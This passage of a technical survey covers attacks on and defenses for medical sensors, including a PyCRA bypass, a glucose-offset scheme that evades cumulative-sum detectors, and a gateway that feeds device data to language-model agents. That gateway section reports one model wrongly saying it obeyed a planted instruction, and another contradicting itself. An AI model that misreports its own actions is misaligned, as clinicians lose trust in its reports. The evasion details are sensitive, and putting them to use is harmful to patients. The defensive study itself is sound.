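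Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA in over 30 experiments on a magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed. At 10,000 samples a second, it reliably detected attackers whose signal took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, it reliably detected those whose signal took only 100 to 200 microseconds. Coils powerful enough for such an attack take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop, so the defence had a comfortable margin. In further tests, PyCRA could also recover the true wheel speed during an attack. The researchers expected the method to work for ultrasound, radar and optical sensors too.

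### How a faster attacker got past it

Optical sensors proved much harder to defend. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) added PyCRA to a medical drop counter, then bypassed the defense completely with a low-cost microcontroller and a few simple components. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the infusion-pump paper that recommended PyCRA.

The bypass works because a digital sensor measures only at intervals. At 200,000 samples a second, a rate that Shoukry and colleagues give for high-end microcontrollers, the gap between samples is 5 microseconds. According to a summary of *Sampling Race* on the research group's website, the attacker's circuit needed 2.8 microseconds to react. If the lamp goes off just after a sample, the attacker's light goes off 2.8 microseconds later, so the receiver is dark by the next sample and the sensor detects no attack.

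As PyCRA argues, an attacker's delay can never be zero, but an attacker can evade detection if the delay is shorter than the gap between samples. That is hard with a magnetic coil and easy with an LED, so the wheel-speed results were weak evidence of how well the defense would work for optical sensors. Turning the lamp back on at reduced strength doesn't help either if the attacker can still detect when it turns off.

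A designer could sample faster, for example a million times a second, which would cut the gap to 1 microsecond and make this attacker too slow. But the next attacker needs only one faster circuit, while the manufacturer has to put faster parts into every sensor. Switching the lamp off just before a sample would also leave the attacker less time, but the lamp's light would still be fading, and the sensor would have to predict that fade very accurately.

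The summary lists two changes that don't depend on speed. The first is to enclose the lamp, the receiver and the measured object so tightly that light can't get in or out. An attacker then can't reach the receiver or tell when the lamp switches off. This is impossible for a radar but realistic for a drip chamber, which is small and stays in one place. A cover that blocked only infrared would still let nurses see the drops. The second is to add a different type of sensor, such as the motor-speed check.

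*Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) proposes a related idea for wrist-worn pulse sensors. The sensor's LEDs would vary in colour or brightness in a random pattern that changes every four seconds, so a recorded pulse would have the wrong pattern. This should stop a simple replay, but a device placed over the sensor could measure each colour as it appeared and respond to it, as the attacker's circuit did with the drop counter.

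### Sensors with nothing to switch off

PyCRA doesn't work directly with an EEG electrode or a thermometer, because these sensors measure existing energy and emit no signal to switch off.

A glucose sensor is harder to classify. It sends out no light or sound, but it applies the voltage that makes hydrogen peroxide react at the electrode. If it removed that voltage at random moments, the current from glucose should fade in a predictable way, while interference picked up by the wire would continue. An outsider would struggle to detect the change because the electrode is tiny and sits under the skin. This is speculation based on PyCRA and would need testing. Electrodes can take a while to settle after a change in voltage, so the check might reduce accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

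A passive sensor can instead have a reference channel. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that picks up the same electromagnetic interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. If the dummy produces a signal beyond its normal noise, interference is probably affecting the real sensor too.

Many cameras already have something similar. Their image sensors include pixels under a permanent cover, which manufacturers use to set the level of black. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, use these pixels to detect radio interference without extra hardware. A covered pixel should contain only noise, so the detector reports an attack when its value exceeds a threshold θ that noise rarely reaches. If the attack adds δ to the value, the chance of escaping detection is

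pʳ, where p = N(θ − δ)

Here N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x, and r is the number of rows the attacker changes. If p is 0.9, an attack on 50 rows escapes detection about 0.5% of the time. This assumes the noise in different rows is roughly independent.

In the best results, the detector had an equal error rate of 0.027, meaning that at one threshold it missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal cases. At that rate, a glucose sensor that takes 288 readings a day would raise about eight false alarms daily. A medical version would need to use a higher threshold or wait for several suspicious readings in a row, which would let more attacks through or delay their detection.

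For glucose, the reference could be a second electrode without the enzyme. It would pick up radio interference but hardly respond to glucose. It would also respond to acetaminophen, which reacts at an electrode even without the enzyme, so it could catch the kind of error that affected the seven-year-old boy after surgery. The two electrodes would need matching wiring and would have to sit close together, because the reference cannot detect interference that reaches only the glucose electrode.

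### Shields, filters and second sensors

Most electronic devices have some shielding and filtering against accidental interference. Makers test them under electromagnetic compatibility standards, but Zhang and colleagues note that devices that pass can still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Xiao and colleagues add that the tests cover only certain frequency ranges.

A filter also can't remove a signal that resembles the real one. The drop sensor had a filter against visible light, but the laser used infrared, as the lamp did. In an EEG, a filter that blocked the injected brain-wave noise would also block genuine brain waves. Patients who wear a sensor at home don't have a shielded room, and Hossen and colleagues say that even such a room may not keep out all interference.

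Interference can also enter through the wiring. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) injected signals into the ground wire that links a building's electrical sockets. Voltage regulators didn't stop the signal because it caused no unusual voltage between the live and ground wires. Inside the device, the signal leaked from the ground wire into the wire carrying the measurement. The attack reached cameras and microphones up to 15 metres away, compared with 50 centimetres and 3 metres in earlier radio attacks. A bedside monitor plugged into the wall might be exposed, but a battery-powered glucose sensor has no ground connection to attack.

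A second sensor is most useful if it works on a different physical principle, because two identical sensors share the same weaknesses, and interference through the power wiring can reach both at once. How the system combines their readings also matters. Xiao and colleagues describe navigation systems that an attacker could mislead through a single sensor, because the software gave that one the most weight. A pump that averaged its drop count and motor speed would still get the rate wrong if interference corrupted one of them, so it should compare them and respond when they disagree. An insulin system has no such second glucose measurement, but it can compare its glucose reading with other signals from the body.

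### Can the conversion be authenticated?

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, argue that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal fundamentally can't be authenticated. Glucose, for example, has no secret key to prove that it produced a sensor's voltage, and the voltage itself doesn't show what caused it.

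PyCRA comes closest to a counterexample, because the random timing of its challenge is a kind of secret. But switching off the lamp reveals that timing, and an attacker who reacts quickly enough can respond correctly. A reference channel can show only that it detected no interference above its noise level. Neither method proves that the signal came from the patient, so the claim is right about proof.

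An attacker may also tamper with the sensor's circuit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, modified the analog circuits of 14 sensors so that a chosen external signal would later disable them or make them report false values. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time on average. Until it was used, the sensors' behaviour was over 97% similar to normal, and one of the two designs responded only to signals that lasted longer than a typical factory test. Attestation wouldn't reveal the change, because the firmware stays the same. But the attacker needs access to the sensor during design, manufacture or repair. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, say that optical imaging and electron microscopy can find physical modifications, but not on the scale of mass production.

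A detector can be useful even if it can't prove where a signal came from. The brightness limit would have exposed the saturation attack on the infusion pump, and the motor-speed check would have exposed the overdose even if the attacker had evaded the limit.

### Range, equipment and access

Many of these attacks are hard to perform outside a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues compared published attacks on sensors of all kinds, and the table gives their main findings.

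| Attack | Range | Equipment | Knowledge of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | Up to about 20 m | Mostly low-cost, but bulkier for long range | Little |
| Sound on motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Usually needs an audio amplifier | Its resonant frequency |
| Laser on optical sensors | Over 10 m | Under $100 in some cases, but hard to keep on target | Little |
| Radio waves | Usually short, often under 10 cm | Often bulky and over $10,000 | Frequencies its wiring picks up |
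| Signals through power wiring | Over 10 m in some cases | Varies, and needs access to the wiring | Frequencies its wiring picks up |

The infusion-pump attack is the most practical of the medical attacks. It worked from 12 metres away with a low-cost laser, although the main tests used a distance of about 10 centimetres and the narrow beam was harder to aim from further away. The attacker needs a clear view of the receiver for several minutes. Someone who can get that close to a patient's bed can often more easily change the pump's settings by hand. The laser's advantage is that its beam is invisible and the pump's settings still look correct afterwards.

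A worn glucose sensor is probably a harder target. Its wiring is short, and the attacker would have to keep a signal source near a moving person for as long as the false readings were needed. But equipment is getting cheaper. Bagley and colleagues report that basic tools for disrupting a chip with electromagnetic pulses now cost less than a few hundred dollars and work from centimetres to about a metre away. Making a chip fail is easier than shifting a glucose reading by a chosen amount, so these tools don't yet let just anyone carry out a precise attack.

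For most patients, accidental interference is a better reason than deliberate attacks to add these checks. A reference electrode responds to a drug or a faulty amplifier as well as to an attacker, and a pump that compares its motor speed with its drop count can also detect a blocked sensor. Such checks are worth having if they cost little and rarely raise false alarms. A random challenge that stops only a skilled attacker standing next to the patient is much harder to justify.

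## Checking readings against the patient's physiology

A reading also has to fit the patient's body. If one sensor reports that the heart has stopped while another still picks up a pulse at the wrist, one of them is wrong, even if both messages carry valid tags. This kind of check needs no secret key and can catch ordinary faults as well as attacks on the electrode, firmware or phone. It is limited by how much bodies vary. Niu and Lam say that differences between patients and unpredictable outside influences make attacks on insulin systems hard to detect, and that there is little time to stop an attack before it affects the dose.

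### One heartbeat, several signals

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical signal, which electrodes on the skin record as an electrocardiogram (ECG). The heart then contracts and pushes blood into the arteries, so a peak in blood pressure normally follows each sharp peak in the ECG. An attacker who replaces the ECG but leaves the pressure signal alone breaks this pattern.

Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018), in *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, built a detector on this principle. It needs a continuous pressure signal, which an ordinary arm cuff doesn't provide, and it works on three seconds of data at a time:

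1. It rescales both signals to run from 0 to 1.
2. It plots them against each other, so that each instant becomes a point and the heartbeats trace a looping curve.
3. It lays a grid of 50 by 50 squares over the plot and marks every square that contains a point, which produces a small black-and-white image.
4. It rebuilds the image twice, once from patterns typical of the patient's own two signals and once from patterns typical of the patient's pressure combined with other people's ECGs.
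5. If the second version is closer to the original, it reports an altered ECG.

The patterns come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few basic images that can be combined to reproduce most of a larger collection. The detector uses ten patterns for each case and learns them from ten minutes of the patient's data. The same researchers had earlier built detectors that used hand-picked features of the heartbeat. The one that checked heartbeat timing needed an hour of training data and took five minutes to reach a decision.

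The new detector was tested on recordings from 33 people, 12 healthy and 21 with arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms). Each person had their own version of the detector, which judged 25 minutes of new data split into 500 pieces.

| ECG given to the detector | Errors |
|---|---|
| The patient's own | 3.78% false alarms |
| From another of the 33 people | 0.47% missed |
| From 64 people outside that group | 1.14% missed |
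| Synthetic, with the patient's typical heartbeat | 1.77% missed |
| Synthetic, with the patient's beat shape but the wrong heart rate | 1.31% missed |

The method also works in reverse, with the ECG as the trusted signal. In that case, it missed 0.71% of swapped pressure signals and wrongly flagged 6.04% of genuine ones.

The miss rates are impressively low, but the attacks were fairly easy to catch. An ECG that is synthetic or comes from another person is out of step with the patient's blood pressure, so the detector could have succeeded on timing alone. An attacker who controlled the sensor's firmware could keep the timing of every beat and change only its shape, for example to hide a sign of heart damage, but none of these tests covered that. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) reports that an earlier detector by the same two researchers had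 over 90% accuracy on subtle changes of shape.

The detector also depends on an authentic pressure signal. Cai and Venkatasubramanian suggest measuring it in the same wrist device that runs the check. They assume nobody can tamper with it, which they call a strong assumption. If both signals passed through a compromised phone first, malware could alter them together.

Researchers later looked for more convenient signals. *Runtime Monitoring and Statistical Approaches for Correlation Analysis of ECG and PPG* (2022) proposes comparing the ECG with an optical pulse signal, which a watch can record. Its software monitors check whether events and intervals in one signal match those in the other.

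*Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) examines the ECG alone. Its neural networks learn relationships within a person's heartbeat that persist from sitting to running, using data from 54 people who each did seven activities. The networks were highly accurate at finding very localised changes, a kind of attack not included in the 2018 tests. But two were sensitive to their training settings, which a manufacturer would have to choose without knowing what an attacker might try.

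### Predicting the next glucose reading

Glucose has no partner signal as close as blood pressure is to the ECG. An AID system does know how much insulin it has given, though, and usually what the wearer has eaten. It can use both to predict the next reading. The difference is the residual:

r = reading − prediction

Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, make the prediction with a model that they describe as the backbone of Medtronic's insulin delivery system. Its central equation is

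change in glucose per minute = P + F − (u + i) × G

where P is the glucose that the body produces, F is the glucose arriving from food, and G is the current level. The body removes glucose at a rate u without insulin's help, and i is the extra effect of insulin. One virtual patient has P = 1.33 and u = 0.0022. If i is 0.0111 and the patient hasn't eaten, glucose stays level at 100 mg/dL, because 0.0133 × 100 = 1.33. If more insulin doubles i, glucose starts to fall by about 1.1 mg/dL a minute. A sensor that went on reporting 100 would then look more suspicious with every reading.

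No prediction is exact, so the detector has to allow for normal errors. A chi-squared test does this by calculating

g = r² / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the residual in normal use. If the normal errors follow a bell curve, g exceeds 3.84 for 5% of genuine readings. With σ = 5 mg/dL, that threshold corresponds to a residual of 9.8 in either direction. An attacker who changed a reading from 130 to 170 would produce a residual of about 40 and a g of 64, far above the threshold.

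Smaller shifts pass this test however long they last. A cumulative sum catches some of them by adding up the evidence from successive readings:

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b)

Here b is an allowance for normal errors. Leaving noise aside, suppose every reading is 9 mg/dL above its prediction. Then g is 81/25 = 3.24, and the chi-squared test raises no alarm. If b is 6, however, S grows by 3 at each reading and passes an alarm limit of 20 at the seventh, after 35 minutes. If every reading were only 5 mg/dL above its prediction, the sum would be 0 + 5 − 6 = −1 each time, which the formula resets to 0, so the alarm would never sound.

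Even with residuals of 5, the error can grow large if each prediction starts from the previous reading. The attacker adds 5 to the first reading, 10 to the second and 15 to the third. Each reading is only 5 above its prediction because the previous false reading raised that prediction. After 16 readings, or 80 minutes, the sensor reading is 80 mg/dL too high and S is still 0. By the correction formula used earlier, an error of 80 would bring the patient's glucose down to 30. Giving more weight to the model's own earlier predictions would make this attack harder, but the model would also respond more slowly to real changes.

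When σ is 5, normal residuals have an average size of about 4, so b has to be larger than that or S will keep growing without any attack. The designer can use a smaller b by adding r instead of |r|, with a second sum for readings that are too low. Normal errors then mostly cancel out, and b could be 2. A steady residual of 5 would now add 3 each time and pass a limit of 30 at the eleventh reading. To keep S at zero, the attacker would have to hold the residual to 2 or less, and would need 40 readings, or more than three hours, to reach an error of 80.

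### Meals that look like attacks

Meals are the main source of confusion, because the model can't account for one unless someone enters it. For the same virtual patient, the equations imply that 75 grams of carbohydrate can raise glucose by up to 2.2 mg/dL a minute, or 11 mg/dL between readings. An attacker who raised the false readings at that rate would produce much the same curve as an unrecorded meal.

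Tosun and colleagues assume that the wearer enters the time of a meal correctly but may misjudge its size by up to 20 grams. Such an error makes the residuals follow a known curve whose height is proportional to the error. The detector collects seven readings over half an hour, finds the meal size that fits them best, corrects the entry, and restarts its prediction. During that half hour, it raises its alarm limit by the largest residual that a 20-gram error could cause, so a misjudged meal rarely sets off the alarm.

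The researchers simulated eight hours with one 75-gram meal, which the patient had entered as 60 grams. The attacker started when the meal began and slowly raised the readings by up to 40 mg/dL. The patient's true glucose became dangerously low while the sensor's readings stayed near the target. The detector estimated the meal at 72 grams without an attack and 79 grams under attack, so it attributed part of the false signal to food. The rest didn't fit a meal of any size, and the alarm sounded soon after the half hour ended. When the researchers kept the higher limit throughout, detection came much later, and an attacker could have avoided it by stopping towards the end of the meal.

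The simulation favoured the detector because the virtual patient obeyed the same equations the detector used, which no real patient does. The simulated sensor was also unusually precise, with random noise that had a standard deviation of only 1 mg/dL. Real sensors are wrong by 7 to 9% on average, or about 10 mg/dL at a glucose of 130. Part of that error is a steady offset, which affects the residual less, but the random part would still be larger than in the simulation. Tosun and colleagues want more attack scenarios tested before any clinical trial. They also acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can choose false readings that don't raise the alarm rate.

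The paper describes earlier detectors built to find faults. In 2011 Facchinetti and colleagues proposed one for patients who are asleep, which largely avoids the problem of meals. Like Tosun's detector, it uses a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate after each reading by an amount that depends on how noisy the sensor is. In 2017 Turksoy and colleagues combined a related filter with statistical patterns from past data. Faults don't adapt to the detector as attackers can, so good results against faults are weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker. Detectors that learn from data can also be as vulnerable as learned controllers to small, calculated changes.

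Fully closed-loop systems don't require meal entries, and without a meal entry this detector couldn't determine when to raise its limit or which readings to use for its estimate. It would have to use the glucose curve both to detect the meal and to check that nobody had falsified the curve.

### Whose body is it?

When a friend wears the patient's sensor, the readings are smooth and physiologically plausible. To detect the swap, the system has to compare the readings with what is normal for the patient. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose a personal model that is updated as new readings arrive. It would run on a server and let data into the patient's health record only if the signals fitted the patient. They give no error rates for it.

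The ECG results above provide some evidence that a detector can tell when an ECG comes from someone else, because Cai and Venkatasubramanian trained a separate detector for each patient. The detectors rarely missed another person's ECG, but the blood pressure in those tests still came from the patient. The study didn't test what happens when a friend wears both sensors, which would produce two signals that match each other.

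Errors were more common in older patients. The detector missed 0.10% of ECGs from outside the group for patients aged 18 to 55 and 1.66% for those aged 56 and over, while false alarms rose from 2.86% to 4.24%. In a preliminary test on the training data, the miss rate was also higher for people with arrhythmias (1.38%) than for healthy people (0.13%). But the arrhythmia group was older, with an average age of 64 compared with 46.5, so the study can't separate the effects of illness and age.

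The evaluation also can't show what happens as one person ages or falls ill, because the training and test data for each patient covered little more than half an hour in total. Cai and Venkatasubramanian expect to retrain the detector from time to time, more often for patients with heart conditions, because waiting too long would produce more errors as the patient changed. But a dishonest wearer could have a friend wear the sensors during retraining, so that the detector learned the friend's readings as the patient's. Their design prevents this by requiring training in a secure place, such as a hospital with a clinician present, but this makes frequent retraining inconvenient.

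Some systems already use the ECG to identify people, which gives attackers a reason to forge one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* describes a defence by Karimian and colleagues that checks whether the ECG fits the person's heart rate variability or the time the pulse takes to travel through the body. Wearers may also alter their own ECGs. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* mentions people who do this to hide or imitate a heart condition, either to mislead an employer or to make an insurance claim.

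Sensors can also test whether they are on the same body. Ngabonziza and colleagues describe a key agreement scheme in which two sensors derive a shared secret from body signals that both can measure, such as the heartbeat. A sensor on someone else would measure a different heartbeat and fail to derive the secret. The scheme doesn't reveal whose body the sensors are on, and the secret may be poorly protected, because a camera can measure a pulse from a distance.

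A glucose trace probably identifies a person much less reliably than an ECG does. It contains only one value every few minutes, and its shape depends on the day's meals as well as on the person. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system could instead check whether the readings respond to the insulin it delivers. For a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, two units should lower it by about 100 mg/dL over several hours. If someone else is wearing the sensor, its readings won't respond to the pump. Meals would make the result harder to interpret, and the check would take hours, during which the patient would receive doses calculated from another person's glucose.

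Readings can be assigned to the wrong patient without any deception. In July 2026, Nova Biomedical (2026) began a worldwide correction for its StatStrip hospital glucose meter. After staff scanned a patient's barcode, the screen could still show the previous patient's details, and anyone who accepted them would assign the new result to the wrong person. The fault did not affect the glucose measurement. Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026) reported no serious harm and told staff to compare the screen with the scanned identity every time. The company had received 24 reports by early August, according to The Ohio State Labs' *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026). The FDA nevertheless puts the recall in its most serious category, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Stop Using Affected Nova StatStrip Gen 2.0 Glucose Meters* (2026).

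A digital signature from the meter would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have covered the wrong name along with the right number. A hospital computer could compare each result with the patient's earlier ones, which would expose a sudden change from 95 to 280. But if the two patients had readings of 95 and 105, no physiological check could tell them apart.

### What false alarms cost

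A check that wrongly rejects 0.1% of 288 daily glucose readings causes about one false alarm every three and a half days, which might be tolerable. The 5% rate that Tosun and colleagues used would cause about 14 a day.

The ECG detector makes a decision every three seconds, or 1,200 times an hour, so its false-alarm rate of 3.78% means about 45 false alarms an hour, or one every 80 seconds. Staff would soon ignore or disable a monitor that sounded that often. Cai and Venkatasubramanian argue that a few false alarms are much better than a missed attack, which is reasonable, but this detector would produce far more than a few.

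The designer can reduce the chi-squared test's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% by raising the threshold from 3.84 to about 10.8. With σ = 5 mg/dL, the test then ignores any residual below about 16 mg/dL, so an attacker can alter readings by a larger amount without being detected.

Another option is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. At 5% per reading, three in a row would occur by chance about once every 28 days if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because a meal the model has estimated wrongly pushes a run of readings in the same direction. Waiting also delays a real alarm by ten minutes.

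Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker targets one wearer in 10,000 each year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, each wearer gets about 105 false alarms a year, so the 10,000 wearers together get more than a million for one real attack. Warning wearers of an attack would almost always be wrong, but asking them to check the sensor would be right more often, since sensors fail far more often than anyone attacks them.

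False alarms can also injure people if the device stops treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) describes pumps that wrongly detected a blockage and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. Those alarms concerned insulin flow, but a system that suspended delivery whenever a glucose reading failed a check could harm patients in the same way, so the choice of response matters as much as the accuracy of the check.

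### Genuine readings that are wrong

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. It traced the fault to one production line. The US action covered about 3 million sensors, and Abbott estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

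Bird and colleagues cite those totals, but the injury count has since risen. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious type, in February 2026. These are reports of harm associated with the sensors and don't establish that the fault caused every case.

The danger of a falsely low reading is too little insulin. A person who sees one may eat carbohydrates they don't need, or skip or delay a dose. An automated system can also give too little insulin. If the sensor reads 100 mg/dL too low and the algorithm holds the reading at 110, the patient's true glucose is 210. Bird and colleagues say that the faulty sensors led to high glucose that went undetected for days.

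Signature checks would have accepted these readings. The sensors were genuine Abbott products on the right patients, and their messages could have been recent and unaltered, with valid tags. Attestation would not have detected the fault either if the sensors were running Abbott's approved software. A second sensor from the same production line might have had the same fault and given similar readings.

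A residual test could also have missed the problem. If a sensor reads too low by the same amount from the first day, each reading is consistent with the one before. A personal model that uses a longer history might detect that the patient suddenly seemed to need a third less insulin after changing sensors, although exercise or a change in diet can have a similar effect. The most direct check is a blood test with a separate meter. The FDA tells patients to do this when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but that depends on the patient noticing something wrong.

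A record of which sensor produced each reading becomes useful once the manufacturer has found the fault. Abbott asked patients to look up their sensor's serial number on a website. An AID system that received an authenticated serial number with each reading could check it against the recall list automatically and warn the wearer the same day. It could not have done so before Abbott published its warning on 24 November 2025, by which time the company already had the 736 reports.

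## Keeping proof of origin through hospital systems and image archives

An insulin pump can check a sensor's signature itself because the reading reaches it almost directly. In a hospital, a reading usually passes through several computers from different makers before any software acts on it, and each may rewrite it for a good reason.

### From the bedside to the model

Suppose a bedside monitor measures a glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the unit that many countries use instead of mg/dL. It signs this record and sends it out:

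monitor M-12, time 14:05, glucose 5.5 mmol/L

A gateway, a computer that collects data from many bedside devices, receives the record and checks the signature. The monitor doesn't know who is in the bed, so the gateway looks up the patient and adds the name. This hospital's electronic records use mg/dL, so the gateway also converts the value:

5.5 × 18.016 = 99.09, stored as 99 mg/dL

Later, a model that predicts which patients will get worse takes the 99 from the record. Such models often rescale their inputs. If glucose in the training data averaged 120 with a standard deviation of 40, the model receives (99 − 120) / 40 = −0.525, with no unit, time or source attached.

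The monitor's signature no longer matches, even though nobody has falsified anything. It covers the exact bytes that the monitor sent, and "99 mg/dL" is a different string of bytes. A program that checks the signature can't distinguish this harmless conversion from an attack that changed 5.5 to 9.5. Even writing 5.50 instead of 5.5, or putting the time before the monitor's name, would break the match. Systems can avoid those trivial failures by using the same fixed format for a record before signing it, but that doesn't help when the unit changes.

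Converting a value back to its original units doesn't always recover the value that was signed. If a glucose monitor signs a reading in mg/dL and the gateway converts it to mmol/L with one decimal place, 97 and 98 both become 5.4. A program that has only the 5.4 and the signature would have to check the signature against both values. If the record keeps only the average of an hour's readings, there are far too many possible combinations of readings to check.

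### Three ways to keep the proof

The simplest remedy is to keep the signed original. The record stores 99 mg/dL together with the monitor's own message and signature. Any later program can check the signature, repeat the conversion and compare the results, so it doesn't have to rely on the gateway's arithmetic. This takes little extra storage. A 40-byte message with a 64-byte signature adds 104 bytes per reading, or about 30 kilobytes a day with a reading every five minutes.

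Every system along the way has to pass on the original data, even if it doesn't use it, and older systems may drop it. The last program also has to compare the value it receives with the original, because otherwise an attacker could change the value and leave the valid original beside it. Sometimes the recipient mustn't see the original, for example when a hospital removes patients' names before sharing data with researchers.

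Alternatively, the gateway can check the monitor's signature, convert the value and sign the result with its own key. Recipients then need only the gateway's public key, but they have to trust the gateway completely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same problem with photographs. Under C2PA, an open standard for recording where a media file came from, a camera can sign each photo, but a cropped or resized photo no longer matches what the camera signed. Editing software can sign the new version, but anyone who compromises that software can forge signatures on any image. In a hospital, one compromised gateway could put valid signatures on false readings for every bed it serves.

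C2PA preserves some proof of origin by letting each new record list the files it was made from, along with their signed records. A gateway could similarly include a hash of the monitor's message in whatever it signs. An investigator who obtained the original message could then check whether the gateway converted it correctly.

The remaining option is to prove that the gateway made only a permitted change. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the gateway would prove this statement:

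I know a value x and a signature s, where s is M-12's valid signature on x, and 99 = round(18.016 × x).

Even a compromised gateway couldn't produce this proof for a reading of 170 unless the monitor had signed a matching value. But it could reuse an old reading that the monitor had signed, so the statement must also cover the time of the reading.

Such a proof is far more than a unit conversion needs, because the recipient can see the 5.5 and do the multiplication. These proofs make more sense when the original has to stay secret, as when a hospital blanks out the face in a head scan or publishes a ward's average without the individual values. They are also immature, and Balan and colleagues found no common standard for distributing them and no complete chain of proofs from the source data to a model's output. For bedside readings, a hospital should keep the signed original if its systems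 can carry it, and otherwise use a gateway that signs the reading again.

### What the hospital standards record

Any of these remedies needs a place in the message for the evidence. The table compares three standards that hospitals use to exchange data.

| Standard | What it can record about a reading's origin | What it authenticates |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 | Sending system, patient, value, unit, time and device | Nothing in the message itself |
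| IEEE 11073 SDC | Device, type of measurement, value, unit, time and validity | The two ends of a live connection |
| FHIR Provenance | Who or what produced or changed a record, when, and from which sources | Whoever signed it, if anyone did |

HL7 version 2 dates from the 1980s and is still common. Its messages are lines of text divided into fields by vertical bars, and one field can name the device. But the sending software fills in that field, so anyone who can send messages to the receiving system can enter a device name such as "M-12". A hospital can separately encrypt and authenticate the connection, but this protects the message only while it travels.

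Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) is a newer set of standards for devices in operating rooms and intensive care. SDC connections can use mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. On the web, usually only the site does this. Mutual TLS gives the gateway good evidence that it is talking to M-12, but once the gateway stores the value, nothing in the value proves which connection it came through.

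FHIR is a newer format for health records, and its Provenance resource is a separate record that describes the history of other records. A Provenance record could show that M-12 measured 5.5 mmol/L at 14:05 and that gateway G-3 converted the value a second later. Of the three standards, FHIR is the best suited to documenting a conversion. A Provenance record can also include a digital signature, but doesn't have to.

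Anyone with permission to edit the database could have written an unsigned Provenance record, though the record still helps staff trace readings from a recalled device. A signature proves who made the record, but the record can still name the wrong patient, as could happen with the StatStrip glucose meter. If only the gateway has signed, the recipient can prove that the gateway reported a reading of 5.5 from M-12, but needs M-12's own signature to prove that M-12 sent that value.

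### A gateway for language-model agents

Language-model agents are new users of the data at the end of this chain. In *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, Gerlach and Fischer (2026) describe a gateway that lets these agents read the state of SDC devices, including measurements and alarms. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which AI applications find and use outside data and tools. An agent can also propose a change, such as a new oxygen setting on a ventilator, but the gateway only checks the proposal and never sends it to the device.

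With each measurement, the gateway passes on the device, the unit, the time and a label for whether the value is valid and current. If it doesn't recognise a device's code for a measurement, it marks the code as unknown instead of guessing. It recognised 7 of 11 measurements from one set of test devices, and none of 11 from an independent example device that used generic codes.

The device side uses mutual TLS, and a test connection without a trusted certificate failed, as it should. The agent can still see stale and invalid values, but they carry a warning label. In one test, a heart rate of 74 was labeled "stale" and an oxygen saturation of 98 was labeled "invalid". The gateway rejects any proposal based on such values. In one case, a sample older than the five-second limit was enough for a rejection. All 14 test sequences, which included delayed, repeated and missing data, gave the expected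 result.

The gateway also keeps a log in which each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, like the readings in Saito's design. When the researchers altered the first of four entries, the gateway detected the change and stopped adding entries. But the hashes can't be used to detect entries missing from the end of the log. If an attacker deletes the last ten of 100 entries, the links between the other 90 are still valid. To make the loss detectable, the gateway would have to send its latest hash regularly to a separate system that the attacker can't change. Checking the log against these saved hashes would also expose an attacker who rewrote an entry and recomputed every later hash.

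Five language models each did 28 tasks three times, such as identifying an active alarm or a stale value, and 414 of the 420 responses passed. These responses cover only 140 combinations of model and task. The six failures were two errors, each made three times. GPT-OSS 20B wrote that no alarm was active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true". GPT-4.1 mini handled a planted instruction correctly but reported that it had obeyed it. A simple program without a language model passed all 28 tasks, so the test shows that these models can read well-labelled data, but not that such simple questions require a language model.

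The labels helped. GPT-4.1 mini passed 81 of 84 cases with the full labels, 75 with a plainer version and 63 with the devices' raw data. But with the plainer version, it found the right alarms and lost points only for using the wrong names, such as "High Heart Rate" where the test required "heart_rate".

The main limitation is that every device was simulated in software. The threat model also excluded forged devices. The gateway accepts only device identifiers on its list and rejected three look-alikes, but an identifier is text that a forger can copy, and Gerlach and Fischer state that matching it is not authentication. An agent that gives some sources more weight than others would therefore rely on labels that the gateway passes on but can't fully verify.

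### Altered CT scans

Medical images travel along a similar chain. A CT scanner builds a three-dimensional picture of the body from X-rays and sends it to the hospital's image archive, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The files use a standard format called DICOM. Radiologists and diagnostic software then open the scan from the archive, usually with no way to tell whether it has changed since it left the scanner.

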